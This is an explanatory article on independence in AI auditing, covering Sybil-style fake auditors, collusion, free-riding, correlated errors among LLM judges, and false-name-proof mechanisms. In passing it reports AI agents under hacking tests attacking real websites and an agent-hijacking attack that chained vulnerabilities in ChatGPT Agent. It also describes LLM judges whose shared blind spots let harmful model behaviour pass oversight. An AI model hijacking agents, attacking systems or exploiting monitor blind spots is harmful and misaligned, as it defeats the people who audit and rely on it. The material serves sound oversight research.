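# Fake and colluding evaluators in AI auditing: identity, independence and collusion among auditors

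## What do AI auditors do, and in what ways can their independence be false?

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the company that develops it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Customers, insurers, investors and governments want these conclusions because they cannot check for themselves. AI companies keep many of the relevant details confidential, often for good reason, and interpreting them takes expertise. The value of an audit therefore depends on the auditor's independence, meaning freedom from control, payment terms, relationships or shared components that would bias a finding or cause several findings to be wrong at the same time. An auditor can appear independent without being so, sometimes without anyone involved being dishonest.

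### Who checks AI systems

An AI company's own staff are the first to test its new models. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outside assessors confirm or supplement that work in what the Forum calls appropriate contexts.

Many of the outsiders are specialist non-profits. METR, for example, measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the kinds of work the company asks outsiders to do. Some run their own tests on an early version of a model, others review the company's methods, and individual experts try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. The share of the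 evidence that outsiders produce varies a lot. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. It ran the retraining experiments and produced the data itself, because few outsiders have the equipment. It asked outside assessors to comment and changed the procedure in response.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. At first CAISI thought an attacker could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about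 half the time.

Certifiers compare a company's processes with a published standard and issue a certificate. Crowds of volunteer or paid raters compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and a website turns their votes into a ranking. AI systems also check other AI systems. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that in automated testing a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, often does the scoring. Human investigators use AI systems too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes three researchers who investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents and had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". They rated the judgement of the agents they used as significantly worse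 than a human researcher's.

The terms "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" overlap in everyday use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. For example, a tester who finds that a model complies with 3 of 100 dangerous requests has carried out an evaluation. If the tester then compares that figure with the company's promise of no more than 1 in 100 and reports that the company broke its promise, the result belongs in an audit. Certification goes a step further, in that a body declares that a product or organisation meets a published standard, and buyers trust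 the certificate without reading the findings, as they do with the organic label on food.

Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor must take on trust from the company being audited. Current audits reach the lowest level at most. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

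An auditor labelled a "third party" may not be independent. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional scheme, in which a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a contractual partner conducts a second-party audit, and an "ostensibly independent" party conducts a third-party audit. According to the paper, some people would call a consultant hired by the company a third party, while others would deny that the consultant's work is external oversight because the company pays for it.

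### From hiring to published report

The terms of these engagements are rarely public, but Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the main terms of its work at OpenAI, so readers can follow that case from beginning to end. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) is about embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company for a set period with access to internal systems. Transluce calls the work an assessment, but an audit would go through the same stages.

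An auditor's independence can be limited from the start if the audited company has a say in who does the audit. OpenAI agreed to a six-week pilot in which Transluce would review the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Other evaluators do take fees. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same rule. It also asks that AI companies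 not own, govern or have other significant business with their embedded evaluators.

The company has the most direct control over access. Transluce gets a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one used only internally, along with the models' written-out reasoning and selected test records. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the gaps. Time is also a form of access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model called Astra before release, but got four. SecureBio cut the scope of its test. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

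Transluce has editorial control over the final report, but OpenAI reads it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee receives the full findings, while the public version omits all results on internal-only models. These terms are still less restrictive than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated their own work product as confidential.

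The auditee chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor can access, sees the draft report and often pays for the audit. The people who rely on the result, such as a regulator or a hospital buying the system, do none of these things.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test of independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests and sustain the work over time. An evaluator with complete editorial freedom therefore fails the test if it cannot repeat its experiment after the company closes its account. In a joint exercise of public institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated data into Kiswahili and co-authored the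 report, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model itself.

### Five ways in which independence can be false

The rest of the discussion uses an invented case. Marlow, an AI company, is about to release a model and promises that the model will not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The promise is false, because the model refuses an openly harmful request but complies when a user splits the same request into innocent-looking steps. Three auditors, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each publish a report saying that Marlow's safeguards work. A customer counts three favourable reports and buys the model.

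Perhaps Alder, Birch and Cedar secretly have the same owner, who ran one test, missed the split requests and wrote up the result under three names. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party controls several identities that others take for separate parties. Marlow may be a victim who paid three fees for one piece of work, or may be the owner.

Now suppose the three firms are real and separate. Alder finds the weakness, remembers that Marlow will soon choose next year's auditors, and describes it as a minor limitation. Birch and Cedar each do the same without consulting anyone. This is collusion between auditor and auditee even if Marlow said nothing, because collusion is an open or tacit agreement to report something other than what the evidence shows. Evaluators do face this pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us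 all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Both are evidence that evaluators are tempted to soften findings, not that any has done so, and Bauer-Kahan's account is second-hand.

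Evaluators can also collude with each other without involving the company. Suppose all three find the weakness, but each worries that it will seem difficult to work with if only its report is critical. Their directors talk and agree on the same mild wording. Marlow's managers believe the three reports, so the company being audited is deceived too.

Free-riding auditors take the reward or credit for checking while relying on others to do it, so they find little that they could hide. Birch and Cedar know that Alder specialises in security, so each reruns a few of Alder's published test questions and signs. Alder knows that two other firms are also auditing, so it halves its own programme. No firm tries a split request, because each assumes that another has covered the unusual cases.

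The remaining possibility is the hardest to spot because no one misbehaves. Each firm designs its own tests, runs thousands of conversations, including split requests, and reports exactly what it finds. But all three use the same language model to score the conversations, and that model judges each message separately and marks every step harmless. The firms therefore have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Shared funders or staff could have a similar effect if they lead evaluators to test for the same risks and neglect the same others. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two. He is a critic writing on his own blog, and a common donor does not prove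 that any finding was wrong, but it does give readers some reason to put less weight on agreement among three evaluators than they would if the three were fully independent.

### Why the remedies differ

The customer sees the same three reports in every case. This makes it hard to choose a remedy, because a measure that fixes one case can fail to help another or even make it worse.

An identity check that searched ownership records would expose the secret owner of Alder, Birch and Cedar. In all the other versions, the three firms would pass the check because they are who they claim to be.

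Changing who pays auditors would weaken Alder's motive to please Marlow, whose business it is afraid of losing. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea the AI developer Anthropic has also endorsed. A pool would not make Birch work harder, though, and it would give all three auditors the same funder.

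Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality, and the AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for companies to admit several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. A reader who can compare the three sets of data is more likely to notice that the evidence is worse than the wording suggests. But if Alder publishes before the others have finished, Birch can copy its findings, and colluding firms can check that each has kept to the agreement. It probably matters a good deal whether evaluators submit their findings before or after seeing each other's.

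A back-check is a second, unannounced check of a sample of an auditor's work by someone else. It would catch Birch's thin testing, and also Alder's soft wording if the second checker has no reason to please Marlow. It would miss the split requests if the second checker scored the conversations with the same language model. Catching those would take a different method, such as having a person read whole conversations.

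### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation. That autumn, California enacted two laws on AI auditors, and nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Far more people will soon rely on AI auditors, but there are few of them. In January, Brundage and colleagues had already listed quickly increasing the number of audit providers without losing quality among the field's most urgent challenges.

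The same few people and organisations appear repeatedly in AI auditing. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, supplied two of the three people who investigated the 2026 break-in, and is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Conrad Stosz is head of governance at Transluce and also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard Transluce will use to document its working conditions at OpenAI. None of this is improper, and a young field has to draw on the people it has. But a customer who wanted three auditors with no funder, former employer or tool in common would have few to choose from.

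## How much does another evaluator add if its errors match the others'?

Suppose Alder and Birch each miss one fault in five. If their misses were unrelated, Birch would miss one in five of the faults that Alder missed, so 4% of all faults would get past both. But both firms score their conversations with the same language model, so Birch tends to miss what Alder missed, and a customer who expects 4% underestimates the share that gets past both. The size of the underestimate depends on the correlation between the two firms' misses, written ρ (rho), which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both firms always miss the same faults.

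### The chance that two evaluators miss the same fault

Write 1 for each fault that an evaluator misses and 0 for each one it finds. If Alder misses a share pA of the faults, the average of its scores is pA and their variance, a measure of spread, is pA(1 − pA). Birch's scores have the average pB and the variance pB(1 − pB). The covariance of the two sets of scores is the share of faults that both firms miss, minus the share pA·pB that they would both miss by chance. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

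P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

With both miss rates at 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. The share of faults that both firms miss is therefore 4% at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, Birch finds 40% of the faults that Alder missed, half as many as it would find if its misses were unrelated to Alder's, and at ρ = 1 it finds none.

The formula is exact for any two evaluators, whether their misses coincide because of a shared scoring model, a shared funder's priorities or a secret agreement. The correlation can also be negative. If Alder and Birch deliberately search in different places, ρ could fall as low as −0.25 in this example, and then no fault would get past both.

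Each ρ applies only to a particular set of faults. Two firms' misses could be unrelated on openly harmful requests but identical on split requests, and an average over both kinds would hide that overlap. The formula also ignores false alarms.

### The effective number of evaluators

For larger groups, researchers usually report an effective number of evaluators. Suppose that n evaluators all have the miss rate p, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. For each fault, take the average of their scores of 0 and 1. The variance of that average is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, while for independent evaluators it would be just p(1 − p)/n. The effective number is the number of independent evaluators whose average would vary by the same amount:

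effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten evaluators at ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent evaluators. As n grows, the count approaches 1/ρ, which here is 2, so even a hundred evaluators would count as fewer than two. The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from interviewing four members of one household than from interviewing four strangers.

The effective number measures how steady an average is, not the chance that every evaluator misses a fault. In an example from Ghanem and Al-Bander's *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), each evaluator misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two is about 0.44, so nine of them count as two. All nine could miss the same fault 4.64% of the time if there are some faults that none of them can catch, or 0.94% of the time if faults vary gradually in difficulty. Data on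 pairs cannot distinguish these cases, so finding out what a whole group will overlook requires testing three or more evaluators together on known faults.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

No one seems to have measured ρ for complete AI audits. Researchers have measured it for language models, including those used as "judges" to score other models' answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. For 349 models on a different leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than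 others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random choice predicts. But a customer relying on two judges is still harmed when both make the same mistake, whether because the judges are alike or because the question is misleading.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while the majority was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

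In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

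The most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Each was wrong on about 32% of the items, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The joint-miss formula implies that both were wrong on about 23% of the items, compared with 10% if their errors had been unrelated. Many of the items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may just be a minority view. But ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors, because the nine evaluators still counted as only 2.7 independent ones on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

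Newer and more accurate models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

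High confidence also does not distinguish shared mistakes from correct answers. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

A group with a low effective number can still be useful. In Kohli's test, the group's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, but identifying the best model would require knowing the correct answers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product descriptions were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but together they still outperformed every individual judge.

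A higher effective number of judges does not guarantee better verdicts either. Hossain and colleagues formed a mixed group of eleven strong and weak judges, which had an effective number of 3.8. The group's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three leading models, with an effective number of 1.4, reached 93.3%. In another experiment, the researchers simulated a weakness that only some of the judges shared, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 as the majority's decisions got worse.

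How many judges a panel is worth also depends on the task and the measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges counted as about two when each answer was simply right or wrong. They counted as 2.3 to 3.8 when the task was to reproduce the spread of human opinion, and as 4.2 to 6.5 on a measure of how varied their errors were. A claim that a panel is "worth two judges" therefore means little without those details.

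The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies makes their errors less similar. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, while Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba were more similar to those of a Gemma model from Google than to those of the smaller Qwen model.

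It is probably better to choose judges by comparing their actual mistakes. Li and colleagues started with groups of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and slightly raised accuracy, even though the new judges were individually less accurate than those they replaced.

### Judges favour models that resemble them

An AI judge can resemble the model it is judging, as well as other evaluators. When it resembles the model, it is likely to approve mistakes it would make itself.

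In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own. Each of 39 models answered the same questions twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

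For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

Kim and colleagues show that a judge model can favor other models because they share its errors, without any built-in preference for them. They used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A weaker model that made the same mistake as the judge was marked correct, while a stronger model that answered correctly was marked wrong. The judge therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

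In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared pairs of responses, and no judge rated its own. Over 9,312 judgments, judges supported responses from their own family 6.7 percentage points more, on average, than the other judges did. The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for blind human ratings, though the human raters often disagreed. Response order affected far more verdicts, with judges picking a different winner in 55% of cases when the same two responses appeared in the opposite order.

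*UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other judges gave them, and found differences from −38% to +90%. Some models therefore rate their own answers lower than other judges do, so a company cannot correct for self-preference by deducting a fixed amount from every score. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a judge and a model as independent verification, because they may agree only because they share training data or have both seen the test questions before.

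### Many judges built on one model are not many evaluators

Running the same judge model several times averages out its random mistakes, but cannot correct a mistake it makes every time. More copies of the judge that Alder, Birch and Cedar share would still miss the split requests.

A second judge adds little if it differs from the first only by a small change in instructions or training. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the group. Adding the second judge raised the group's effective number of judges by only 0.11. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation within a model family was 0.53. If that held for larger groups, any number of judges from one family would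 count as at most 1.9 independent judges.

These tests cover particular models and tasks, and a developer could perhaps train one model into judges that differ more. Giving the same model different evidence may be more useful. A judge that reads whole conversations could detect a request split across several messages, which it would miss reading one message at a time. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to groups of judges that accept the same false facts. Where the risk of a shared mistake is high, it sends claims that the judges have accepted to a further check against evidence. That check adds information that another vote mostly would not.

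### Grading independence on three axes

An auditor's customers will rarely know ρ, so Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grading an audit by things that outsiders could check. Their proposal covers audits of AI agents (systems that plan and act with limited supervision) and audits that agents carry out. They ask who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor and auditee share, and where the evidence comes from. They grade each answer from 0 to 3.

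| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Components shared with the auditee | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same company and reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the AI provider controls |
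| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records in an externally witnessed log, so that later changes are detectable |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure computing that would expose invented entries |

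The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who uses the auditee's model and relies on the agent's own account would get 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade would be 0. If a company does not disclose its components, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's proofs apply only to a simplified model in which each shared component sometimes causes auditor and auditee to miss the same fault, and all other misses are independent. In this model, removing a shared component never increases the correlation between their misses. Adding auditors with the same components cannot reduce missed faults below the number those components cause, so one auditor with different components can be better than any number of similar ones.

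Ghanem and Al-Bander's argument for using the lowest grade is less secure, because it only works if a 2 for control represents about as much protection as a 2 for evidence. They acknowledge that they have not proved their grading scheme meets this requirement.

They then calculated how different audits would perform on an invented agent that checks invoices. They chose the inputs themselves, so the results show what their mathematical model implies and are not evidence about real audits. An internal team using a second agent from the same model family, with ordinary provider logs, would report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Other plausible inputs gave between 2.0% and 15.7%.

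In this calculation, hiring an outside firm helped little if the firm used the auditee's model family. With tamper-evident records, such a firm reported 8.9% of faults of the type it was worst at finding, while an internal team with different technology and strong records reported 51.6%. The calculation leaves out anything human auditors would find themselves, which could matter a lot in practice, and it doesn't penalize false alarms.

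The calculation also showed a weakness in the overall grade. Audits with a grade of 1 found anywhere from none to 51.6% of the faults they were worst at finding, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. They also propose minimum grades for low-risk, high-risk and safety-critical systems, but describe these as placeholders. They propose setting real thresholds by planting known faults in agents and measuring how many get past auditors that share different components with those agents, but they have not yet run that experiment.

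There are two further reasons for caution about the grade for shared components. First, using a different vendor's model earns a 2, although models from different vendors often make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander recognise this, and calculate from Kohli's result that up to 46% of a judge's misses might have a common cause. An engineering standard for safety electronics expects 0.5% to 5% in diverse equipment. Second, errors can match for reasons other than shared components. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

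The grades also compare each auditor only with the auditee. Alder, Birch and Cedar could each get a 2 for using a different model from Marlow's, even if all three used the same model. A customer with three reports would need to compare the auditors' components with one another too.

### Shared tools also make results comparable

Evaluators still have a good reason to share tools. If Alder scores Marlow's model with one judge and Birch scores a rival's model with another, the customer cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the judges, and it could easily come from the judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families were on a panel changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented the families equally. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that judges have different preferences, with only three of four favouring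 or penalising responses for their length.

Using the same judge for both models removes this source of confusion, but the comparison can still be wrong. If the judge resembles Marlow's model, it may consistently favour Marlow. And if it cannot recognise split requests, the two companies' scores will be comparable but won't measure how their models handle split requests.

The risk of sharing depends on what evaluators share. A shared format for reporting how much access a company gave is unlikely to make anyone miss a fault. A shared list of test questions is riskier, because every evaluator will miss whatever the list omits, and a shared scoring model can make them all misread the same results.

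Evaluators could get most of the benefit by running a small shared test with the same judge and using their own methods for everything else. They would still need to check the shared judge against cases with trusted answers. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate check for each combination of judge and model. The correction methods that Hossain and colleagues tried need about 100 such cases.

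## How can one actor pose as many evaluators, and what do identity checks achieve?

If one owner runs Alder, Birch and Cedar as a Sybil attack, the second and third reports add nothing to the first. The owner can hide this by varying the wording and the examples. So a customer who wants three opinions first needs to know that the three names belong to three parties. Computer scientists learned how hard this is to establish when they built networks where strangers' computers had to rely on each other.

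### Douceur's argument

Some of these networks store copies of a file on several computers, so that no single dishonest computer can destroy it. This protection fails if the computers are really one machine. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked how a participant could tell whether the computers were separate.

In his model, participants know each other only through messages, and no trusted authority vouches for anyone. Some participants follow the rules, while others do whatever their resources allow. Everyone can use encryption that no one can break. The model otherwise favors the defenders, because it assumes that every message arrives and no one can jam the network.

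Encryption lets a stranger prove that it is the same party as yesterday, but it doesn't show that two strangers are different parties. The only direct way for them to show that is to do something that one party could not do alone. Imagine a registrar who keeps a pool of AI evaluators and gives each applicant a week to analyse a large set of conversations, on the assumption that no one could analyse two sets in that time. Douceur proved four results that limit what such a test can achieve:

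- An attacker can pass as many parties as its resources allow. If the test is easy enough for a two-person evaluator, a company with fourteen times the capacity can pass it under fourteen names.
- The registrar must test everyone at once. Otherwise the same staff can pass under one name this week and another name next week, for as long as they like.
- Vouching does not solve the problem. If the pool accepts anyone whom four members vouch for, four dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of fakes. Fewer than four can do the same if they have the resources to pass the test under enough names.
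- Members who vouch must also coordinate their tests. Suppose 20 honest members each test applicants whenever it suits them, and four vouchers are enough. An attacker with the capacity of just one evaluator can show a different name to each of five groups of four, and the pool will accept all five names.

The last result also means that a system can survive fewer attackers. If each dishonest party can present five names, a pool that still works when a third of its names are false can tolerate only one dishonest party in fifteen.

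Without an authority, a network is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone validates all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

His argument applies most directly to evaluators whom no one has met, such as volunteers who rate chatbot answers on a website or AI agents that test other agents. It applies less directly to Alder, whose office a regulator can visit. But an authority helps only if it gives each party just one name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the solution researchers cited most often, and notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one name.

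### Rewards that invite extra names

A party will use extra names only if it gains from them. Economists have therefore looked for rules that are false-name-proof, meaning no participant ever does better by using more than one name.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) studied auctions in which people can bid on combinations of goods in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. In the standard design, each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Suppose one bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival wants only the pair, which it values at 12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it instead bids 7 for one good under each of two names, each name pays only 5. Without either name, the rival would win the pair, worth 12, and the other name would lose its good, worth 7, so the others would gain 5 overall. The bidder's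 total payment falls from 12 to 10.

Changing the payment formula cannot fix this without sometimes giving the goods to the wrong bidder. Suppose a rule always gives the goods to those who value them most, and no one can gain by lying or using extra names. Two small bidders each want a different good and value it at 10, and a rival values the pair at 12. The small bidders should win. Each would still win by claiming a value just over 2, so the rule cannot charge either of them more than about 2. A single bidder who values both goods at 10 each could pose as these two and pay about 4 in total, so the rule cannot charge it more than that under its own name. Now suppose a bidder values the goods at only 5 each. It should lose to the rival, but if it claims to value them at 10 each, it wins both and pays about 4. It gains by lying, so no such rule exists.

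Voting is even more vulnerable to false names. According to *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010), the best false-name-proof rule for choosing between two options is to follow the voters if they all agree and otherwise to flip a coin. A coin flip would therefore decide even a vote of 100 to 1. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide is also vulnerable, as is appointing auditors at random, because each extra name gives an actor another chance of being chosen.

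The prospects improve if names cost something. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule under which a tied option has a 50% chance of winning and each further vote adds one percentage point. A voter then has no reason to buy an extra name that costs more than 1% of what winning is worth to them. Under majority rule, one extra vote could raise the chance from 50% to 100%.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) lists single-good auctions as passing the test, whether the winner pays its own bid or the second-highest. Rules for dividing a cake or sharing a cost generally fail, and paying evaluators is similar to dividing a cake. If a customer splits $300,000 equally among three evaluators, each gets $100,000. If the owner of one enters a second time, the money is split four ways, and that owner gets $150,000 and can write both reports from the same tests.

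A buyer could try to remove this reward by penalising large groups. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) considers a buyer who needs several components and an owner who pretends that one component is several components with different owners. The proposed rule adds a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of participants. In the worst case, any rule that prevents such splitting makes the buyer overpay by a factor that roughly doubles with each further component. In audits, such a penalty would also favour one large auditor over three small ones, even when the customer wants several opinions. Paying for each new weakness found would probably work better, because a second name that repeats the first one's tests would earn nothing. However, an honest evaluator who confirmed someone else's finding would also earn nothing.

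### How many fakes it takes to control a panel

Marlow has a larger prize in view than an evaluator's fee. Suppose that the registrar's pool contains 20 honest evaluators, all of whom would report that Marlow's model complies with split requests. Marlow secretly adds k fakes that will approve anything. The registrar draws three names at random, and the majority decides. The chance of a fake majority is the number of possible panels with two or three fakes, divided by the number of all possible panels:

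P(fake majority) = [20 · k(k − 1)/2 + k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6] / [(20 + k)(19 + k)(18 + k)/6]

With 5 fakes, 200 panels contain two fakes and 10 contain three, out of 2,300 in total, so the chance is about 9%.

| Fakes added to 20 honest evaluators | Fakes hold a majority | All three are fakes | At least one is a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| 20 | 50% | 12% | 88% |

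If a favourable verdict is worth $1 million to Marlow, 5 fakes are worth about $91,000 in total, or $18,000 each. With 10 fakes, the value rises to about $25,000 each, because the first few fakes rarely sit on the same panel. The value per fake peaks at about $26,000 with 14 fakes, which have a 36% chance of forming a majority. If each fake costs more than $26,000, which is 2.6% of the verdict's value, buying any number of them loses money on average. This assumes that Marlow cares only about expected profit and risks no punishment.

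It also assumes that Marlow uses the fakes for only one verdict. If they stay in the pool while Marlow seeks ten such verdicts, each fake is worth up to $260,000.

If the registrar required all three evaluators to approve, the break-even cost of a fake would fall from $26,000 to about $7,000, so even a modest cost would deter Marlow. But a single fake could then block a good product, and a rival of Marlow's with 5 fakes in the pool would have at least one on half of all panels. A split verdict should therefore probably lead to a further check instead of a rejection.

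### Entry fees, deposits and slow reputation

Charging each evaluator $26,000 to join would make the single-verdict attack unprofitable, but honest evaluators would have to pay it too. In a pool of 20, each evaluator sits on 15% of panels, so an honest one would need to make a profit of about $173,000 per seat to recover the fee. Making registration last longer doesn't help, because the fakes would also get more use out of each name and the fee would have to rise in proportion. The fee would have to be even higher because the fakes would also earn money from their seats.

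Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that entry fees work badly when participants differ in wealth. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats also keeps out honest participants who are poor. Marlow could easily afford a fee that would exclude a university research group.

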